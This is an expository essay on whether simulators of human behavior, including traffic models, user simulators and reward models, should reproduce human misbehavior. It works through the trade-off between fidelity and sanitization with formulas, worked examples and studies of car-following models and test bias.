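# Should a model of human behavior reproduce human misbehavior?

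## What does it mean for a model of people to reproduce their misbehavior?

A human behavior model is a program that produces or predicts what people would do in a given situation. Self-driving car engineers use such models to simulate other drivers on virtual roads. Developers of AI assistants use them to play customers the assistant can practice with and to rate its answers in place of people, and social scientists use them as substitute survey respondents. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) adds role-play characters and simulated students to the list. Most of these models learn from records of real people, who make errors, break rules, lose their tempers and lie, so whoever builds a model has to decide how much of that behavior to keep.

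Running a red light is a simple example. For *SIND*, Xu, Shao and colleagues (2022) flew a drone over an intersection in Tianjin, China, in the summer of 2021 while a second camera filmed the signals. In seven hours of recording, they counted 29 cars, 698 bicycles and 1,072 motorcycles running red lights. They chose the site partly because they expected rule-breaking there, so these rates are not typical. Suppose an engineer trains a simulated driver, a modeled road user that shares the virtual road with the vehicle under test, on tracks like those of the 29 cars. May the simulated driver run the light too?

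Several recent systems treat human misbehavior as something a model should not reproduce. *TerraZero* (2026), a simulator whose drivers learn by playing against one another rather than from recordings, deducts reward whenever a car crosses the stop line on red, and can stop or remove the car. The labeling scheme in *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) counts both running a red light and sitting still at a green one against a simulated car's validity, though real drivers do both. *SceneDiffuser++* (2025), a city-scale traffic simulator, even presents compliance with traffic lights as a sign of "high realism". But *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind a public competition run by the self-driving company Waymo, defines realism as matching the full distribution of human behavior, which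 makes a city where nobody ever runs a red light unrealistic.

### Fidelity and cleanliness

A model of people can have two different virtues. Distributional fidelity is the degree to which it produces each kind of behavior as often as people do, and in the same circumstances. Normative cleanliness is the degree to which its output is free of violations of a chosen norm, such as the traffic code.

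Suppose 2 of every 100 recorded drivers who face a red light drive through it. A perfectly faithful model would do the same 2% of the time, so it can't also be perfectly clean, or free of misbehavior. An engineer has to choose between the two, and better engineering can't remove the conflict, because it comes from how the recorded people behaved. If all 100 had stopped, a model could be both faithful and clean. A simulation is sanitized if misbehavior is missing from it or rarer than among real people, whether or not anyone intended that.

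A model can also be unfaithful by misbehaving too much. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways in which a user simulator (a model that plays the human side of a conversation with an AI system) can fail. It can show behavior that real users rarely show, such as a customer swearing in every conversation, or it can lack behavior that they do show, as when no customer in a simulated population ever swears.

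Mehri and colleagues measured the gap between real and simulated users by having a language model describe how each user behaved in conversation. They sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters and compared how the two groups were distributed across them. On coding tasks, two sets of real users differed by 0.028 on a scale where 0 means identical, while the closest of 24 simulators differed from real users by 0.246. The clusters mostly capture ordinary variation in how people phrase and pace their requests, so the 0.246 reflects how poorly the simulator matches real users in general, and only partly reflects missing misbehavior.

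### Kinds of misbehavior

Misbehavior here means human conduct that falls short of a stated norm, whether or not the person meant to break it. One driver may run a red light because he never saw the signal, and another because he saw it but was late for work. Psychologists have reason to distinguish the two. Reason, Manstead and colleagues (1990), in *Errors and violations on the roads*, asked 520 drivers how often they committed various errors and violations. The answers fell into three groups: violations, dangerous errors and relatively harmless lapses. Violations declined with age, but errors did not. The team concluded that errors come from the way a person processes information, while violations need to be explained by motives and social setting. These findings all rest on self-report, which the team acknowledges is a weakness. Women reported more lapses than men, but they may have just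 been "more honest".

Later versions of the questionnaire added aggressive violations. Vahedi, Shariat Mohaymany and colleagues (2018), in *Aberrant Driving Behaviour, Risk Involvement, and Their Related Factors Among Taxi Drivers*, gave one such version to Iranian taxi drivers, and its items are good examples of misbehavior on the road. For conversation, Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, built simulated customers who behave badly on purpose. Together, and with one addition, these sources suggest sorting misbehavior into four kinds.

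Honest error is a failure of attention, memory, knowledge or judgment. For example, a driver turning left nearly hits a cyclist who has come up alongside, or a customer asks a booking assistant for a window seat when the system doesn't offer seat selection, or hits "send" halfway through a sentence. Small slips such as typos, filler words and unfinished utterances also count. *TRACER* (2026), a study of simulated users, lists the absence of these slips among the reasons why judges took the simulated users for machines.

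In a deliberate violation, a person knows the rule and breaks it, usually without wishing anyone harm. For example, a driver ignores the speed limit on a residential road, or an office worker pastes a confidential client file into a public chatbot to save an hour.

Incivility is hostility toward the other party. The taxi drivers rated how often they got angry at a certain type of driver and showed it any way they could, and they averaged 2.24 on a scale from 0 (never) to 5 (nearly all the time). After a few failed bookings, Shim and colleagues' impatient customer writes, "Stop wasting my time and just get it done!"

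Deception or malice, the added kind, is behavior intended to mislead or harm. For example, a driver brakes suddenly to stage a collision and claim the insurance, a customer falsely reports that a parcel never arrived, or a paid annotator clicks through comparisons without reading them. The usual sources provide little data on this kind of misbehavior, because the driver questionnaire has no category for fraud and a drone recording of a staged crash looks much like a recording of an accident.

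In all four cases, there has to be a norm before any behavior can count as misbehavior. Shim and colleagues also simulate customers who wander off topic and complain when the assistant ignores their small talk. These customers are hard to serve, but they are misbehaving only if the builder has a norm against such behavior.

Some apparent misbehavior never happened. In Waymo's public driving dataset, about 15.7% of vehicle tracks at signals seemed to run a red light until Yan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Traffic Signal Data Quality for the Waymo Open Motion Dataset*, repaired the signal labels, after which the estimate was 2.9%. A model that copies the difference is copying a labeling fault. (The repair assumes that most drivers obey the lights, so it may have hidden some real violations too.)

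### What the model is for

What a copied fault does depends on where the model sits. There are four common places.

A model of people may serve as the environment for testing another system. The misbehavior is then part of the test. For example, a simulated driver runs a red light, and whether the vehicle being tested brakes in time counts toward its result. Similarly, a test of an assistant may include a simulated customer who gives the wrong order number and then blames the assistant.

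A model of people can help train another system as a practice partner or as a grader, and its misbehavior affects the learner differently in each role. A practice partner that misbehaves gives the learner experience in coping with misbehavior. For example, a self-driving car that has met many red-light runners in simulation can learn to look before moving off on green. A grader supplies feedback, so the learner adapts to whatever the grader rewards, including its mistakes. If a simulated annotator, a model standing in for the people who rate or compare AI outputs, copies a tired rater who picks the longer answer without reading either, the assistant in training learns to write longer answers. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, note that simulated users now fill both roles, writing the customer's messages and judging the result.

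Or the model may stand in for a population that a researcher wants to study. A synthetic persona is a language model told to answer or act as a described person or member of a group, and its faults become part of what the study finds. If a thousand personas filled in the driver questionnaire, each would have to reproduce both the speeding and the human reluctance to admit to it.

Finally, the model may itself act, by driving a real car or advising a real person, and then a fault copied from people can do real harm. This use is technically close to the others. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) observe in their survey, *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, that the same methods for modeling a single driver can be used to control an automated vehicle and, with many copies of the model, to simulate the traffic around it. The goals differ,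 though. Montali and colleagues list safety, comfort and progress as the objectives of a vehicle's planner, and distributional realism as the objective of a simulation.

### How the models learn

Imitation learning fits a model to recorded behavior. In its simplest form, behavior cloning, the record is a list of situations $s_i$, each paired with what the person did, $a_i$. Training adjusts the model $\pi_\theta$ to make the average mismatch $\ell$ as small as possible:

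$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(\pi_\theta(s_i), a_i)$$

Even the choice of loss $\ell$ affects whether a model reproduces misbehavior. Rahmani and colleagues give squared error as the usual choice for continuous actions such as braking. The output that minimizes squared error is the average. If 98 drivers brake hard at a red light, 2 keep going, and nothing in the data distinguishes them beforehand, the cloned driver will brake slightly less hard than the 98 did, every time. It never runs the light, even though nobody chose to remove that behavior.

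Imitation can also produce misbehavior that people don't show. A simulated driver's small mistakes add up until it reaches situations that no recorded driver was ever in, where it has no example to copy. Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2023) report in *Learning Realistic Traffic Agents in Closed-loop* that simulated drivers trained by imitation alone frequently collide or leave the road in unrealistic ways. Because these crashes aren't copied from people, removing them makes the model both more realistic and better behaved. This is a good argument for cleaning, and a large part of the case for it.

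Reinforcement learning doesn't need recordings of human driving. The model acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts toward actions that bring higher rewards. Penalizing infractions trains it to avoid them, but doesn't necessarily make it drive more like a person. *Analyzing Closed-loop Training Techniques for Realistic Traffic Agent Models* (2024), which compares methods for highway traffic, concludes that a reinforcement signal "can destroy realism", but that some combinations of training methods improve performance.

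The likelihood of recorded data under a model is the probability that the model gave to what people did. If a model gives each of the 100 drivers a probability $p$ of running the light, the likelihood of the record, in which two of them ran it, is $p^2(1-p)^{98}$. This peaks at $p = 0.02$ and is zero at $p = 0$, because a model that rules out running red lights gives no probability to the two violations that occurred. Montali and colleagues score their entrants on this principle, using 32 simulated futures of each scene to estimate how probable the real future was.

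Zhang and colleagues combine imitation and reinforcement in a way that puts fidelity and cleanliness into a single formula. Their simulated drivers should

$$\text{minimize } D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P^{\pi} \,\|\, P^{E}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{P^{\pi}}[R] \ge 0$$

Here $P^{\pi}$ is the distribution of the model's driving and $P^{E}$ that of the recorded humans. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far apart they are. The reward $R$ is −1 for an infraction and 0 otherwise, so the condition holds only if infractions never happen. In training, they turn the condition into a penalty with an adjustable weight. They count collisions and driving off the road as infractions, but not running red lights. They also note that the condition may not change the ideal solution, since the human recordings may contain no infractions.

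The direction of the KL divergence matters when 2% of drivers run red lights. The best model that never runs them copies the other 98% of drivers exactly, and its divergence from the humans is $-\ln 0.98$, or about 0.02. The divergence in the other direction, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P^{E} \,\|\, P^{\pi})$, is infinite, because the humans do something the model never does. A developer who measures only in Zhang and colleagues' direction, the first one, will hardly notice that the violators are missing. Mehri and colleagues report both directions, with smoothing to keep the numbers finite. The first rises when a simulator invents behavior, and the second rises when it misses behavior.

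Language models pass through the same kinds of training. In pretraining, the model learns by imitation to predict the next piece of text in a vast body of human writing, including its insults and mistakes. Instruction tuning continues the training on requests paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer the annotators prefer. The language model then learns, by reinforcement, to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is therefore also a model of human behavior, specifically that of the annotators, and it can copy their misjudgments.

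All this produces a polite and helpful assistant. A developer who prompts it to play a furious customer wants realistic behavior from a model that someone else trained to behave well. In a preliminary experiment on writing tasks, Mehri and colleagues found that a small pretrained model behaved more like real users than the same model did after its later training. This is direct evidence that the training matters, but it is limited because it comes from one pair of models.

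### Three aims for a traffic simulation

Even builders who want fidelity may want different things by it. Rahmani and colleagues complain that their field has no agreed meaning for "realistic simulation", and they separate three aims, which may need different models, training and metrics. A simulation can match the statistics of real traffic. It can react plausibly to whatever the automated vehicle does, including things no recorded vehicle did. Or it can reproduce the mental processes that cause human driving. (They put reproducing the logged data under this last aim too, which is odd, since a replayed log contains no mental process at all.)

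Replay shows how much the aims differ. A replayed car does exactly what a real person did, but it holds its course no matter what happens in front of it, and Montali and colleagues warn that replay makes real drivers look much more aggressive than they are. If a simulation adds a vehicle in the path of the person who ran the light in Tianjin, the replayed car will hit it, though the real driver might well have braked.

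Models of causes represent the mental processes behind a driver's behavior. In a drift-diffusion model, for instance, the driver gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for going or waiting. Rahmani and colleagues cite work in which such models reproduce the whole spread of human response times, including the rare late responses on which crash risk depends. Other cognitive models predict the errors that follow from overload or inattention. But many of these models use handwritten rules and run in simplified settings.

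A simulated driver that has a 2% chance of running each red light will, over enough lights, match the recorded rate. But it will pull out in front of a truck as readily as onto an empty road at midnight, which a driver in a hurry would not do. And if the city installs a brighter signal, the simulated driver will still run 2% of red lights, although real drivers who had been overlooking the old signal would begin to stop.

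## How does removing misbehavior change what a test reports?

Suppose a company tests a booking assistant on simulated customers, and all of them are polite. Among its real customers, a share $e$ is hostile. The assistant fails in a fraction $g$ of conversations with polite customers and a fraction $b$ of conversations with hostile ones, so its true failure rate is

$$R = (1-e)\,g + e\,b$$

The clean test reports $g$, which misses the truth by

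$$R - g = e\,(b-g)$$

The error is the share of people who misbehave times the difference between the failure rate with them, $b$, and the failure rate with everyone else, $g$. The same arithmetic applies when a self-driving car is tested around drivers who run red lights. If the builder reduces the share of misbehavior from $e$ to $e'$ instead of removing it all, the error is $(e-e')(b-g)$. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) contains a proof for two groups of people and a version for many groups.

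Survey statisticians use the same formula for people a census misses. According to *Weighting a Census as a Non-Probability Sample* (2026), Uruguay's 2023 census missed mostly people in vulnerable groups, and its results are biased because those people differ from the people it counted. If a census misses people at random, the second factor is close to zero and the averages are about right.

### Small errors and large ones

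The error is negligible when either factor is small enough. Even if half of all users make typos, a test without typos gives the right failure rate as long as typos don't make the assistant fail more often. And if only one user in 10,000 is hostile, an assistant that fails with every hostile user has a true failure rate just 0.01 percentage points above the clean result, which a company can ignore if its assistant fails in 2% of conversations.

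A carmaker can't ignore even a small absolute error from removing misbehavior, because crashes are rare. A hypothetical self-driving car crashes in one of every million encounters with lawful drivers and one of every thousand with red-light runners. If 1% of drivers run the light, the true rate is about 11 crashes per million encounters, but a test without red-light runners reports 1. The error is only a thousandth of a percentage point, yet the test misses about ten of every eleven crashes.

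The error can also be negative, and then the clean test makes a system look worse than it is. For example, a speeding driver who pulls away from the car behind leaves it more room to brake. Something similar can happen with language models. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2026) put 570 multiple-choice questions to four low-cost models in seven tones, from flattering to threatening. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 89.4% right with no preamble and 90.7% with a threat, such as "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you." But if 5% of users made threats, a test without them would understate the model's accuracy by less than 0.07 percentage points.

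More often, rudeness seems to hurt performance. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) found that models did better with neutral or very polite prompts than with very rude ones in 27 of 36 comparisons, and worse in 5. The best-known result in the other direction comes from Dobariya and Kumar's earlier paper, also called *Mind Your Tone* (2025), in which ChatGPT-4o scored 80.8% on very polite prompts and 84.8% on very rude ones, using 50 questions. That result did not replicate in their 2026 experiments, where the difference for the same model was under half a point on both 50 questions and 570.

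### A reversed ranking

Companies often run a test to choose between two systems, and then a modest error can lead to the wrong choice. Say 5% of users are hostile, and assistants A and B fail at these rates:

| | Polite users | Hostile users | Clean test | Real population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 2% | 40% | 2% | 3.9% |
| Assistant B | 3% | 10% | 3% | 3.35% |

A fails less often than B on the clean test, but B fails fewer real users. The formula gives the last column as $0.95 \times 2 + 0.05 \times 40 = 3.9$ for A and $0.95 \times 3 + 0.05 \times 10 = 3.35$ for B. The clean test understates failures by 1.9 points for A but only 0.35 for B, because B handles hostility much better. If it understated both by the same amount, it would still rank the assistants correctly.

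The two assistants fail equally often when $2 + 38e = 3 + 7e$, which gives $e = 1/31$, or about 3.2%. A company with a smaller share of hostile customers than that should buy A, so the clean test ranks the assistants correctly for some buyers.

In Dobariya and Kumar's 2026 data, ChatGPT-5-nano beat ChatGPT-4o on neutral questions, 82.4% to 81.3%, but lost to it on threatening ones, 71.2% to 79.3%. By the same calculation, ChatGPT-4o comes out ahead overall only if more than about 11% of questions contain threats, which would be an unusually high share. The evidence is broader for whole conversations. Three studies cited in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) found that switching the user simulator can change the ranking of the models under test.

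### Why similarity scores can miss the loss

A builder might hope to catch the problem by measuring how closely the simulated people resemble real ones. As with the missing red-light runners, though, the Kullback-Leibler divergence is small in one direction and infinite in the other. Let $p$ be the distribution of real conversations and $q$ the same distribution with the hostile 5% removed. Each polite conversation becomes slightly more common, by a factor of $1/0.95$, so

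$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_x q(x)\ln\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} = -\ln 0.95 \approx 0.051, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \infty$$

The first number measures how much more often the simulator produces a conversation than real people do, using conversations drawn from the simulator. That ratio is the same modest factor for every conversation drawn, because the simulator never produces hostile ones. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on training image generators, points out that an item with zero probability under the model contributes nothing to a comparison in this direction, however common it is in reality.

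The second comes from drawing conversations from real people and measuring how much more often people produce each one than the simulator does. One draw in 20 is hostile, and for those the ratio is infinite because the simulator never produces them. Language model pretraining penalizes errors in this direction. According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), the infinite penalty forces a model to keep some probability on everything in its training text, including the abuse.

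An infinite score isn't much use to a builder either, because one missing harmless phrase is enough to cause it. Neither direction of the score depends on the system under test. Removing the hostile 5% of users scores 0.051 in one direction whether the resulting error is A's 1.9 points or B's 0.35. Removing the 5% who never use capital letters would also score 0.051 in that direction and infinity in the other, and would probably leave every failure rate unchanged.

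Total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, is easier to interpret. Here it is 0.05, the share of conversations removed. By the many-group version of the error formula, the error is at most this distance times the gap between the highest and lowest group failure rates. A builder who knows only the divergence gets a looser bound. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$, so a divergence of 0.051 allows a distance of up to 0.16. For assistant A, whose gap is 38 points, this means an error of at most about 6 points.

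More elaborate measures can miss faults too. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, planted ten faults in simulated users, one at a time, and checked whether published sets of measures gave the faulty versions lower scores. Three sets detected five or six of the faults, and a fourth detected none. One fault amounts to sanitizing, because the researchers told simulated users to approve work that had errors or missing requirements. Even the best-performing score from the VISTA toolkit almost always rated a population of these agreeable users above the ordinary simulated population.

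The researchers' own set of measures detected all ten faults. But its population-level scores detected the approval fault no better than chance when it affected 10%, 25% or 50% of a population's conversations, and succeeded only when it affected all of them. This suggests that the scores would also fail to reveal a missing 5%. Another fault, which made simulated users leave before checking the work, raised the scores. The ordinary simulated users wrote more messages than real people, so cutting their conversations short brought the averages closer to real ones.

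### Turning misbehavior down

Many builders discourage misbehavior without banning it. Exponential tilting is a simple model of this:

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{-k\,c(x)}$$

Here $c(x)$ is 1 if conversation $x$ contains misbehavior and 0 if it doesn't, and $k$ sets how strongly the builder discourages it. (The symbol $\propto$ means that the right-hand side still needs rescaling to add up to 1.) With $e = 5\%$ and $k = 3$, the share of misbehavior falls to

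$$e' = \frac{0.05\,e^{-3}}{0.95 + 0.05\,e^{-3}} \approx 0.0026$$

where the $e$ in $e^{-3}$ is the mathematical constant 2.718. Hostile conversations go from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 383. In a test with this population, A fails 2.1% of the time and B 3.02%, almost the same as in the fully clean test. A much gentler tilt is enough to pick the wrong assistant. Any $k$ above 0.46 takes the hostile share below 3.2%, where A pulls ahead.

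Tilting also removes the only clear warning that hostility is missing, because the second divergence is no longer infinite. At $k = 3$ the two divergences are only about 0.04 and 0.10, even though 95% of the hostility is gone. When $c$ is a graded score, tilting reduces the worst behavior most. For example, if rudeness scores 1 and threats score 2, $k = 3$ makes rudeness 20 times rarer relative to polite conversation and threats 400 times rarer. If the system under test fails mostly when people threaten it, the builder has removed nearly all the evidence of those failures.

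Language models used as simulators have usually been through something close to this. In RLHF, developers typically charge the model for moving away from the original model $p$. With $r$ as the reward, the training objective is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[r(x)] - \frac{1}{k}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$$

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) includes a proof that exactly one distribution maximizes this, and it is $p(x)\,e^{k\,r(x)}$, rescaled. If the reward is −1 for misbehavior and 0 otherwise, this is the tilt above. A small penalty for moving away from the original gives a large $k$ and a strong tilt.

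The penalty for diverging from the original model does little to protect rare human behavior, because it uses the direction of the divergence that barely registers omissions. At $k = 3$, deleting the hostile 5% of responses adds a penalty of $0.051/3 = 0.017$ and raises the average reward by 0.05. The optimum removes almost all of them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that as the penalty gets weaker, the model concentrates on the highest-reward responses among those the original could already give.

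This calculation is an idealization, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) acknowledges when it uses tilting in place of the full training procedure. Real reward models score many qualities at once, and real training only approximates the optimum. We can use the calculation to explain why a trained assistant might play a hostile customer badly, but not to predict how badly.

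### What reweighting can't restore

A builder who knows the tilt can undo it after the test by giving each conversation the weight $p(x)/q(x)$. At $k = 3$ each hostile conversation counts about 19 times and each polite one about 0.95 times. The corrected failure rate is right on average, but very noisy. A test of 1,000 conversations will contain only two or three hostile ones to represent the 50 that a real population would supply, and about 7% of such tests will contain none. (Testers of self-driving cars use the same weights the other way round, simulating extra danger and then discounting it.)

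If the simulator gives hostility zero probability, the weight is $0.05/0$, and there are no hostile conversations to apply it to. The clean test contains no information about $b$, which could be anything from 0 to 100%. With 5% hostile users, assistant A's true failure rate could be anywhere from 1.9% to 6.9%, and B's anywhere from 2.85% to 7.85%. These ranges overlap, so the clean test can't show which assistant is better, however many conversations it includes.

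*Transfer Importance Sampling* (2022), a paper on vehicle testing, states that a reweighted estimate is unbiased if the test gives some probability to every real-world situation in which the vehicle could fail. A builder can therefore drop behavior that can't cause a failure without biasing the estimate, but has to know that it can't before running the test.

In *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024) estimated how often a simulated car crashes while overtaking. They chose which dangerous scenarios to emphasize by working out what would endanger a stand-in for the car. When the stand-in drove more conservatively than the car, the test neglected scenarios that were dangerous for the car, and the estimated crash rate failed to converge to the true one even after they reweighted the results. Adding two less cautious stand-ins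 fixed the problem. Here the model of the car was too cautious, rather than the traffic around it, but the missing evidence has the same effect.

To correct a test that leaves out misbehavior, researchers can estimate $b$ from hostile conversations collected elsewhere and put it into the formula. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the quality of those conversations.

### When the share is unknown or keeps changing

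The formula also needs $e$, which is often unknown. A company can count the insults in its chat logs, but it may have no logs for a product it hasn't released. In that case, it can still report $g$ and $b$ separately. Anyone choosing between A and B then only has to judge whether more than 3.2% of their users will be hostile, which is easier than estimating the exact share.

*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) takes a more cautious approach. The evaluator assumes only a minimum size for the groups that matter, say 5% of the population, and reports the system's performance on the worst-served group of at least that size. The evaluator therefore doesn't have to guess any particular group's share of the population. But the method searches only the data it has, so it can't find hostile users if someone has removed them from the dataset.

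A harder problem is that $e$ may depend on the system. Shim and colleagues wanted realistic escalation, so their simulated impatient customers get angry only after the assistant fails or keeps them waiting, and each further disappointment makes an outburst more likely. If real customers behave similarly, A and B will face different populations. Suppose A provokes 8% of its users and B only 3%. With the failure rates in the table, A now fails 5.04% of the time and B 3.21%, a much wider gap than before. Similarly, some drivers may start cutting in front of a robotaxi once they learn that it always yields, and recordings made before it arrived won't show this.

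Reweighting doesn't solve this. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), it works only if the original data cover the new population and people within each group behave as they did before. Reweighting can therefore correct for data with too few impatient customers, but not if those customers have become angrier since the data were collected.

When customers get angry because A is already failing, it is also hard to tell how many failures their hostility causes. A might have failed some of the hostile conversations even if the customer had stayed polite. The size of the test's error therefore depends on how the builder removes the hostility. If the builder drops the hostile customers, the test reports the 2% in the table. If the builder keeps their requests but has polite simulated customers make them, the figure is higher. For example, if A would fail 30%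 of those requests even with polite customers, the test reports 3.4%, only half a percentage point below the true rate.

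## What goes wrong when simulated drivers never crash?

Traffic engineers left crashes out of their simulations long before anyone used a simulation to test a self-driving car. Most of them were studying congestion, and they gave each simulated driver a car-following model: a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed, the gap to the car in front, and how fast the gap is closing. The best known is the Intelligent Driver Model, from *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations* by Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000). A driver with speed $v$, gap $s$ and closing speed $\Delta v$ changes speed at the rate

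$$\dot v = a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{4}-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^{2}\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

The first two terms in the brackets move the car toward its desired speed $v_0$. The last term makes it brake and grows quickly once the gap is shorter than the desired gap $s^*$. The desired gap is a standstill distance $s_0$, plus the distance the car covers in $T$ seconds, plus an allowance for closing speed. The constants $a$ and $b$ are the driver's maximum acceleration and comfortable braking rate.

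### Why the simulated driver always stops

Suppose a car is doing 20 meters per second, about 45 mph, and there is a stationary car ahead. Jin (2025), in *Provably safe and human-like car-following behaviors*, lists typical values for the constants: $a = 0.73$ and $b = 1.67$ m/s², $T = 1.6$ seconds and $v_0 = 30$ m/s. With these and a standstill gap of 2 meters, the formula gives:

| Gap | Steady braking needed to stop in time | Braking under the model |
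|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 1.0 m/s² | 0.3 m/s² |
| 120 m | 1.7 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |
| 50 m | 4.0 m/s² | 12.9 m/s² |
| 20 m | 10.0 m/s² | 84 m/s² |

From a distance the driver brakes gently, and up close brakes much harder than necessary. Write $B = v^2/2s$ for the braking needed to stop in time. When the car is closing fast on a stationary obstacle, the model's braking is roughly $B^2/b$. If the driver needs twice the comfortable rate, the model brakes at four times the comfortable rate, and the need shrinks. Differentiating $B$ shows that this always happens:

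$$\frac{dB}{dt} = \frac{v}{s}\,B\left(1-\frac{B}{b}\right)$$

$B$ falls whenever it is above $b$, so every emergency becomes a comfortable stop. Treiber and colleagues describe this as drivers overreacting to get the situation under control, and they list accident-free behavior among the model's advantages.

The simulated driver avoids crashing because it perceives speed and distance perfectly, reacts instantly, and can brake with unlimited force. The 84 m/s² in the last row is about nine times the figure Jin gives for emergency braking on a dry road. A real driver at that speed would hit a stationary car 20 meters ahead.

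Simulated drivers do sometimes collide. Jin cites a proof that one common method of updating the cars in small time steps can let a car run into a stopped one. *Simulation to Scaled City* (2018) added a separate safe-following rule to the Intelligent Driver Model to guard against collisions. *Evaluating Parametric Car-Following Models in Naturalistic Congestion* (2025) compared five models on 60 recorded sequences. The Intelligent Driver Model and two others never collided, but two cruder models without a hard minimum distance collided in two of the sequences. These collisions come from the arithmetic or from a weak braking rule, so a tester can learn little from them about how people crash.

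A driver who never crashes is a sensible simplification for studying traffic jams. Treiber and colleagues simulated stretches of German freeway up to 13 km long to find out how different kinds of congestion form. If 10,000 cars each drive 13 km, they cover about 81,000 miles. At the average US rate for 2005, 206 crashes per 100 million miles, they would be expected to have 0.17 crashes, so leaving crashes out hardly changes the traffic.

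A safety test measures crashes, so simulated drivers who never crash can hide a dangerous fault. Suppose a self-driving car brakes hard for shadows. On a real road, a driver behind it who is looking at a phone will sometimes hit it. In the simulation, the driver behind always stops in time, so the fault seems only to make the ride less comfortable. The same simulation can't show whether a collision warning prevents crashes, because there are none to prevent.

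### Adding the mistakes back

In *From Existing Accident-Free Car-Following Models to Colliding Vehicles*, Hamdar and Mahmassani (2008) compared several acceleration models and developed alternatives in which vehicles could crash. They loosened the usual safety constraints to different degrees and concluded that the same basic structure could handle both normal daily traffic and extreme situations, such as an evacuation. Loosening a constraint makes crashes possible, but it doesn't explain why a driver failed to brake.

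In the same year, *Development and Validation of an Errorable Car-Following Driver Model* (Yang, Peng and colleagues, 2008) described an attempt to build the reasons for human mistakes into a simulated driver, so that engineers could test safety technology on it. The researchers had recordings of 78 people who each drove a test car for four weeks, 83,000 miles in all. They first used these to build a simulated driver whose acceleration varied randomly around a desired value, much as real drivers' acceleration did. This driver reproduced normal behavior and its occasional deviations, but didn't crash.

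They then added three weaknesses. The driver noticed changes in closing speed only in steps, because people can't perceive small differences in speed. At random moments the driver became distracted, and for a while its perception of traffic and its control of the car stayed frozen. The driver also reacted to what it saw after a varying delay. Each weakness alone might be harmless, but the driver could crash if several coincided or if the car in front braked at the wrong moment.

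The simulated drivers crashed 272 times per 100 million miles, compared with an estimated 120 for US drivers. The team calculated that estimate by taking the national rate of 206 for all crashes and keeping the roughly 60% that were front or rear collisions. The national rate includes only crashes in police records, while a simulator records every collision, however minor.

Yang, Peng and colleagues attribute the excess to missing warnings, because a real driver drifting toward a crash may notice brake lights or hear a passenger shout. Their measure of distraction may also have contributed. They treated a driver as distracted whenever the car's behavior fell more than one standard deviation from their model's prediction. If ordinary variation follows a bell curve, this would count attentive drivers as distracted about a third of the time. Still, a rate 2.3 times too high is far more useful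 to a developer of collision warnings than a rate of zero.

### How often drivers do something extreme

Modelers typically represent human inconsistency as random variation, as in that first, crash-free driver. They usually assume that deviations follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, in which extreme values are very rare. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* that this assumption is why simulators calibrated on ordinary driving produce too few crashes.

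They trained a neural network to look at 2.4 seconds of traffic and predict a car's acceleration 0.2 seconds later. The network outputs a mean, $\hat y$, and a standard deviation, $\hat\gamma$. If the car's actual acceleration is $y$, the normalized residual is

$$\bar\sigma = \frac{y-\hat y}{\hat\gamma}$$

For example, if the network predicts zero acceleration with a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s², and the driver brakes at 1.5 m/s², the residual is −5. Dividing by $\hat\gamma$ puts calm and hectic traffic on the same scale.

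Let $\delta$ be the share of residuals larger than $|\sigma|$ in either direction. The shifted power law is

$$|\sigma| = a(\delta^{k}-1), \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \delta = \left(1+\frac{|\sigma|}{a}\right)^{1/k}$$

Here $a$ is a positive scale (unrelated to the $a$ in the car-following formula) and $k$ is a negative number that controls how fast extreme behavior becomes rarer. Subtracting 1 is the "shift", which ensures that $\delta$ is 1 when $\sigma$ is 0, as it has to be.

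Chen and colleagues fitted the law to human driving in Germany, the US and China, and to automated driving that included Waymo's cars and many vehicles on adaptive cruise control. The average $R^2$, a measure of fit where 1 is perfect, was about 0.97 for both human and automated driving. The worst fit, 0.74, was for sideways movement on a Chinese freeway. The law also worked well with $a$ fixed at 5, and $k$ then averaged about −0.21 for both. With those values, 3.7% of residuals lie beyond five standard deviations and 0.5% beyond ten.

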